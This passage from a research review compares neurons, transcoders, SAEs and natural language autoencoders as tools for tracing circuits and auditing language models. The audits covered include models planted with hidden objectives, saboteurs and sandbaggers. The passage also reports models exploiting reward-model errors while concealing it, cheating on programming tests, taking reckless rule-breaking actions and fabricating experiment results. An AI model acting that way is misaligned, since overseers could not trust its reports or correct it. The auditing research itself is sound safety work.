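| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

They then multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every one of the six groups except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state, as one would expect if these neurons supplied the intermediate step.

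The experiment shows that small groups of neurons can influence separate steps of a computation. It doesn't show that the 23 neurons are the whole circuit, since 234 others also had high scores. The researchers chose the neurons after seeing the steps that Anthropic had found, but an auditor investigating an unknown behaviour would have no such guide. They also chose a multiplier separately for each group. The group names describe only what the neurons seem to do on this prompt, and in other contexts one of the "Dallas" neurons might reasonably be called a Houston neuron.

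### Grouping neurons automatically

A follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), automates the selection and labelling. For every neuron in a circuit, it calculates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. Language models write and score one description of each group's inputs and another of its effects. The analyst still has to choose the number of groups.

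Using the whole prompt matters because nearby words often don't explain a neuron's activation. In Llama, the eight preceding tokens explained most of the activation only in the first three layers.

On eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.78. For effects on the output, the automatic descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's scored 0.65. The automatic scores are for the best of 20 attempts, which favours the language model.

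ADAG then sorted the neurons from all 50 questions into 64 groups. The intact model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Ablating a group labeled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating a group for the first token of capital cities made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Most groups had little effect when ablated alone.

Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that led Llama to give dangerous advice about leftover pills in 28% of replies. Silencing one group of 13 neurons raised this to 88%, but it also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%. Doubling the activations of 23 neurons that responded to the word "ridiculous" raised the share of harmful replies from 28% to 90%. Both effects fit the groups' labels. But silencing a third group, labeled "urgent medication reminders", stopped the harmful replies completely.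 The researchers think this group handles instruction-following in general, so its label would have misled an auditor.

### The case for transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, argue that transcoders are better suited to circuits than SAEs are, because their latents take the place of the MLP's neurons. At a single token, the direct contribution of latent i to a latent j in a later layer is

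contribution = aᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where aᵢ is the activation of latent i, dᵢ is the direction it writes to the residual stream, and eⱼ is the direction that latent j reads. The second factor is the same for every prompt. An analyst can therefore ask what generally activates a latent, not just what activated it once.

Neurons have fixed weights too, so this is an advantage only over SAEs. The case against neurons is that transcoder latents are easier to understand, but Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoder latents only with SAE latents. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, they found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents.

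At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed cross-layer transcoders. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where a(k) lists the activations of the latents that read at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) holds the directions they write at layer ℓ. If several layers would otherwise each need a latent for the same feature, one can now do the work of all of them, which makes circuits shorter. The largest version for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents.

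One circuit shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some latents track the approximate size of the sum, and others track its last digit. When researchers reversed the latents for an input ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still correct, but the last digit was 8, as if the model had added 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the latents for an input ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The circuit is therefore a better guide to which part of the answer will change than to the exact number.

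These circuits also need a lot of manual work. Pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by a fifth, but it often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers then group the latents by hand.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic accept that their method could use MLP neurons instead of the transcoder and still give useful insights. They consider the transcoder worth training because it makes circuits clearer and smaller. Arora and colleagues object that the Anthropic team never ran the most direct test, which would keep the tracing method and replace only the units. For its neuron baseline, the Anthropic team instead set weak activations to zero and measured how well the model still predicted text.

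### What the latents leave out

Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with the largest cross-layer transcoder they had trained for it. The new model's top prediction matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. The test was deliberately hard, because it left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. Still, a circuit traced in the new model could differ a lot from the original model's computation.

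Researchers can correct the mismatch for any single prompt by using a local replacement model. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, explains that this model adds the reconstruction error back, which preserves the original MLP outputs. The error becomes a node in the circuit with no inputs. Suppose an MLP raises the logit of "Austin" by 5 and the latents account for 4. The error node supplies the other 1, and the circuit doesn't show where it came from. If a hidden behaviour depends on the error, the trace ends at that node. Neuron circuits don't have this gap because neurons account for the entire MLP output.

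Matching the output on one prompt also doesn't guarantee that the circuit uses the same steps as the model. Cross-layer transcoders are especially prone to this mismatch because their latents can skip layers. In a toy model with a known circuit, they replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which the sparsity penalty encouraged. In the capitals example, a "Dallas" latent could write "Austin" directly into a later layer, and the circuit would then omit Texas even if the model had used it. The Anthropic circuit did include Texas, but an auditor can't assume that a step missing from a circuit is also missing from the model.

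Tracing a computation through neurons still leaves part of it unexplained. Both RelP and the Anthropic method hold the attention weights constant, so neither explains why the model attended to "Dallas".

### A benchmark for locating variables

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a set of units isolates a particular variable in a computation. In 17 + 25, for example, the variable could be the 1 carried to the tens column. The researchers copy the units' values from a run on 30 + 47, which has no carry, into the run on 17 + 25. If the units hold the carry and nothing else, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

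These are results for Llama 3.1 8B, as the percentage of interventions with the expected outcome, averaged over layers:

| Variable | Trained directions | Coordinates | SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, simple multiple choice | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Position of the answer, science questions | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Carry in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

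For the first column, an algorithm learned new directions from examples of the variable. For the next two, it used the same kind of examples to choose among existing coordinates or latents. The last column shows the effect of copying everything.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are no better than neurons, but they use "neuron" for any coordinate, and the coordinates in these tests came from the residual stream. The result counts against SAEs, since their latents did worse than coordinates that have no special role in the architecture, but it isn't evidence for MLP neurons, which the tests didn't include. The algorithm could also select many coordinates together, so its success doesn't mean that any single coordinate has a clear meaning.

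Trained directions did best on all four variables, but an auditor can train them only after deciding what to look for. A low score may mean that the model doesn't use the variable. For example, a model that adds by combining an approximate sum with a last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to, may not need to carry. A low score could also mean that the variable doesn't lie along a fixed direction. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from methods that use nonlinear functions to locate variables, which suggests that some variables are stored this way.

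The benchmark also scores methods for finding circuits of whole attention heads and MLPs. Arora and colleagues tested RelP on these tasks and measured the average gap between faithfulness and 1 across circuit sizes. The gap was 0.08 for RelP and 0.74 for random circuits, but a much simpler gradient method also scored 0.08. RelP therefore has a clear advantage only for smaller units such as neurons.

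### Training a model to have simple circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the model itself. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many units.

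The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they trained an algorithm to find the smallest circuit that still performed well when the rest of the model was mean-ablated. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

One circuit, for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has only 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

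One circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the text, so extra tokens should dilute the signal and cause mistakes on longer lists. The model did make these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction like this is stronger evidence for the circuit than a high faithfulness score, because the researchers hadn't used the long lists to find the circuit.

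The approach can't yet help with the models auditors most need to examine. Gao and colleagues describe weight-sparse models as extremely inefficient and unlikely ever to match the best models. They had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also tried training a sparse model to imitate an existing ordinary one, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. The results are preliminary, and an auditor using such a copy would again be inspecting an approximation.

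In February 2026, a replication on three language tasks raised doubts about the pruning. It mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, but the circuits didn't always match what the model had been doing. One test ran the pruning algorithm on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Pruning can therefore create a small, accurate circuit itself.

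Other circuits worked differently from the full model. In one, an attention head that normally focused on the name attended equally to every token. Some nodes changed their meaning after pruning. In another test, the researcher pruned a model 100 times using only sentences in which two people had opposite genders. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when the two people had the same gender, though the full model was right 81% of the time.

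These results don't show that the OpenAI circuits are wrong. The replication ablated nodes by setting them to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller and possibly less faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues also checked their hand-analysed circuits with further interventions, and the prediction about long lists supports at least one of them. The criticism applies to the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training makes models easier to understand.

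Circuits in ordinary models can also score well while omitting neurons that matter. Suppose one neuron outside a circuit raises the correct logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Ablating both leaves the logit unchanged, so the circuit can have perfect faithfulness and completeness without them. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by attribution instead of searching for the set with the best score, so their scores are less likely to depend on such cancellations, but their tests can't rule them out. A stricter test would ablate random subsets of the neurons outside the circuit, because some subsets would contain only one of the two.

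## What neurons and learned features have contributed to audits

A circuit explains a behaviour that the auditor already knows about. In an audit, the auditor first has to discover the behaviour, so researchers test their tools on models with a deliberately hidden behaviour. In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran such a test as a blind audit, in which four human teams examined a model without knowing what its developers had planted in it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three teams found the hidden objective.

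### A model trained to please its grader

The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes its training. The developers first gave it invented documents about a University of Oxford study. According to these documents, reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, share 52 mistaken preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes and against advice to see a doctor. The developers then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. The auditor therefore had to discover that the model was exploiting errors it believed reward models make, not just find a few odd habits.

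Earlier successes on this model depended heavily on access to its training data, so it is hard to tell how much SAE features contributed. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 project at Anthropic, AI agents did the work of the human teams. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. If the texts that most activate a latent include the documents about the Oxford study, the SAE may be little more than an indirect way to search the training data.

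Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test with an SAE trained only on general text, and it didn't reliably improve the agent's results in any setting. The agent found latents for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that linked the habits. Using ordinary text search, agents that could search only the pretraining text often found the invented documents almost immediately. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they looked mainly in the data from later stages.

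A developer auditing its own model has the training data, so an SAE could still be useful as a search tool. But it would have to find something that a text search misses, and it did not do so in this test.

### Fifty-six planted models

AuditBench covers 14 planted behaviours, so its results depend less on the details of a single model. Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct for each behaviour. Half of the 56 models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from documents describing it. Some models were trained more thoroughly than others not to confess.

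The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool, and it could also hold ordinary conversations with the model in every run. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
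| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply with a fixed opening, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Most of their value came from the second model, which wrote varied prompts and collected the replies. When the agent had to write its own prompts for these methods, it succeeded in about 35% of runs, no more often than with conversation alone.

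For the SAE tool, the researchers ran the target on 50 general prompts and recorded the 50 strongest layer-50 latents at each token. A language model then discarded the tokens whose latents had no common theme. The tool gave little benefit on any type of model.

The averages obscure one case in which the SAE clearly helped. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. For one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with conversation alone and in eight of 16 with the SAE. Latents related to AI governance and to criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and its questions exposed the bias. The agent did better still on this model with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 with each of two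 prompting tools.

Whether tools helped also depended on how a model acquired its behaviour. The benchmark's five white-box tools, which use a model's internals, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the milder training against confession. They lowered it by about four percentage points on models with the more thorough training. It is unclear which group better resembles a model that developed a hidden behaviour by itself. All 56 models were narrowly retrained for the benchmark, which can leave unusually clear traces in the activations.

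All five tools used vectors from the residual stream rather than single neurons. They were the SAE, the activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and a method that converts activations into likely next tokens. AuditBench therefore doesn't compare neurons with latents, and the SAE's poor result isn't evidence that neurons would have done better.

### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

A tool can produce the right evidence without improving the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One of the three reasons they give is that the agent may hardly use the tool. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had the plain-text method without a second model, it never tried the method. Another reason is that a noisy tool can distract the agent from questions that would have worked. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued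 these false leads.

The third reason applies most directly to SAEs. It is easier to recognise that a latent fits a hypothesis than to think of the hypothesis. One model with a planted behaviour cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the tests it had been given. The SAE tool returned latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. But the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for this kind of cheating.

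The success rates therefore measure the tool and the agent together. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable agent might have understood the clue. A better agent would also learn more from conversation alone, so it's hard to predict whether SAEs would do better by comparison.

Evidence can get lost in a similar way in audits that use no interpretability tools. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but its overall report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A human auditor who read the most suspicious conversations identified all five models correctly within two hours.

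These saboteurs made no attempt to hide, so the result doesn't show that reading conversations is enough when a model tries to hide. In another blind test from 2025, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors without access to internals failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

### Planted bias in medical models

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested SAE features on a task closer to a practical audit. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, giving young patients aggressive treatment, or giving Asian patients low doses. They kept the 163 models that learned their bias well.

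An agent built on the open model Gemma 4 31B received ten of a model's answers and could then question the model further. In separate conditions, it could also use SAE latents, steering towards honesty, or the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce. The researchers relabelled the SAE's latents using hospital notes so the descriptions suited the subject. A judge scored the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

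All three tools helped with the racial bias, but white-box tools made the age bias harder to find. Steering lowered the average score on the age bias by 0.21 points. In one case, a steered model invented a lithium prescription, and the agent pursued a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium without ever testing the effect of the patient's age.

The tools worked better on biases that the models wrote about more openly. When models chose the biased answer, their written reasoning gave race as a reason in 79% of cases, sex in 44% and age in 9%. The tools helped with race bias, which was the easiest to find by reading the reasoning, and failed on age bias, where an auditor most needed them. Three biases are too few to establish a rule. One possible explanation is that a model that puts a concept into words also represents it in a form these tools can detect.

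The agents also used little of their budget, averaging 3.4 of their 15 available turns with conversation alone. As with AuditBench, a more persistent auditor might have learned more from the same information.

### Investigations with single neurons

The medical audits left out neurons too, so the evidence for neurons comes from investigations of particular behaviours, including the neuron circuits for state capitals and medical advice. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has built an interface that uses Choi and colleagues' descriptions of Llama's neurons. A user enters a prompt, sees clusters of strongly active neurons with their descriptions, and can suppress a cluster and run the prompt again.

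In a comment on *introducing transluce a letter from the founders*, a reader reported using Transluce's tool to correct a counting error. Llama had answered zero when asked how many times the letter r appears in "berry". The active clusters included neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed them, the model correctly answered two. The reader had tried for some time to debug such errors with SAEs before succeeding with neurons.

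This is a useful demonstration of the workflow, because the user could infer a possible cause from the clusters and test it at once, but it is weak evidence about neurons in general. The comment describes only one prompt and doesn't mention a control in which unrelated neurons were suppressed. Suppressing those might also have changed a wrong answer. The user also knew the right answer and could stop on reaching it, whereas an auditor searching for an unknown behaviour wouldn't know which change in the output to look for.

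Researchers could test a neuron tool the same way as the SAE tool. The agent would receive descriptions of strongly active neurons in the planted models, and the prompts, budget and number of guesses would stay the same. Choi and colleagues' method already covers a smaller Llama model, so the main obstacle is probably the cost of describing every neuron in a larger one.

### Probes and steering directions

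An auditor who already has a concept in mind may be able to use a probe instead of neurons or latents. A probe is a classifier trained on activations from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. It learns the direction that best separates the examples, whereas an auditor using an SAE relies on one of its latents lying close to that direction.

Probes beat SAE latents on the artificial data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, and trained directions beat them at isolating variables in Llama 3.1 8B.

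However, many tasks are too easy to show which method works better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares ordinary probes with probes on SAE latents over many datasets. On one dataset, all the listed scores fall between 0.965 and 0.999, while on a harder one they range from 0.551 to 0.856.

Steering directions have a more mixed record in audits. Steering along the honesty direction made AuditBench results much worse, but steering along a direction computed from prompts that tend to draw out confessions beat conversation alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. Steering requires the auditor to choose the right concept, and "honesty" may have been a poor choice for models that responded by inventing faults.

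In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers wanted to know whether the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. They took the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matching prompt that didn't, and used it to strengthen or weaken the model's recognition of tests. They didn't need an SAE or a list of neurons because they already had a clear question.

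### The case for SAEs in open-ended searches

Defenders of SAEs can accept all these results and still argue that a probe detects only what the auditor thought to test for. A probe for deception, for example, can't reveal a loyalty to a foreign government. An SAE learns its latents without labels, so the active latents can include concepts that the auditor would never have named. When an agent audited the AuditBench model that opposed regulation, for instance, it got a subject to ask about from the latents.

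The argument holds only if the SAE has a latent for the unexpected concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that SAEs may capture only concepts that appear often and directly in their training text, and so could miss an idea the model pieced together from hints in many documents. The latents for chocolate and other individual habits, with none for the objective behind them, are consistent with this concern.

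SAEs are also no longer the only unsupervised option. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues does a similar job with text in place of latents. It consists of two language models:

1. The verbaliser receives one activation vector and writes a short description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small reconstruction errors, and improves the reconstructor at the same time.

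Both start as copies of the model under study and are first trained on summaries of the text that produced each activation. At that stage the descriptions account for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and by the end of training they account for 60% to 80%. The reconstruction target does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so their accuracy needs separate tests.

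Agents with an NLA could identify the Haiku model's hidden objective without access to training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found that the NLA described this behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The SAE, which was trained on the same kind of general text, did not help the agent in this way.

Some of the choices in this test favoured the NLA. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, and an NLA at a later layer didn't mention the concept. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from internals, which they thought earlier rules had undervalued. The verbaliser started as a copy of the planted model, so it had learned from the invented documents, and its descriptions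 may draw partly on that knowledge instead of on the activation alone. That doesn't matter much to an auditor who only wants a lead, but it weakens any claim about what a particular activation contains.

NLAs also produce false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a source that was not in the text. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about details, and statements that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The researchers could check statements about the input text, but they had no comparable way to check statements about the model's reasoning, which are the ones an auditor cares about.

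Activation oracles have a worse version of this problem, because the auditor's question can suggest an answer. Simply rewording the question changed the scores of the researchers' own oracles by up to ten percentage points. A description that mentions Russian when the question didn't is better evidence that the model is representing Russian than a "yes" to a direct question about it.

### What Anthropic reads from internals

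In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes trying activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs on the model before release. Attribution graphs trace how features contribute to an output.

In one case from that audit, early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer untranslated. This is the strongest published case because the researchers confirmed the lead with evidence from outside the model.

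SAE features helped to explain another fault. A rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and the SAE features served as a check on this hypothesis. The attribution graph supported it, since a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question and outweighed a feature for the tool's result.

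Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview. The SAE's latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods. The researchers used gradients to find the latents that influenced the output, which addresses the objection that an active latent may have no effect. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to complete a user's task, and that its internals indicated awareness that these actions broke the rules.

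By September, the analysis of internals in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relied on NLAs. An investigator agent based on Claude read conversations alongside the NLA descriptions and looked for places where the two differed. The findings fell into ten patterns, including awareness of being tested that the model never mentioned, and awareness that it had made something up. Anthropic judged that none indicated a significant misalignment concern.

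In one published example, the model claimed that a new game strategy had won decisively in its test runs. It had no tools for running code, so a reader could see from the conversation alone that the claim was false. According to the NLA descriptions, the model was inventing the experiment, which would make the claim a knowing fabrication instead of a mistake. That distinction matters for alignment, but researchers can't yet check the kind of statement it rests on.

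The September analysis was also limited to conversations that other monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and all the activations came from an early version of the model. It can help explain why the model did something suspicious, but it is much less informative about hidden behaviour that never triggered the monitoring.
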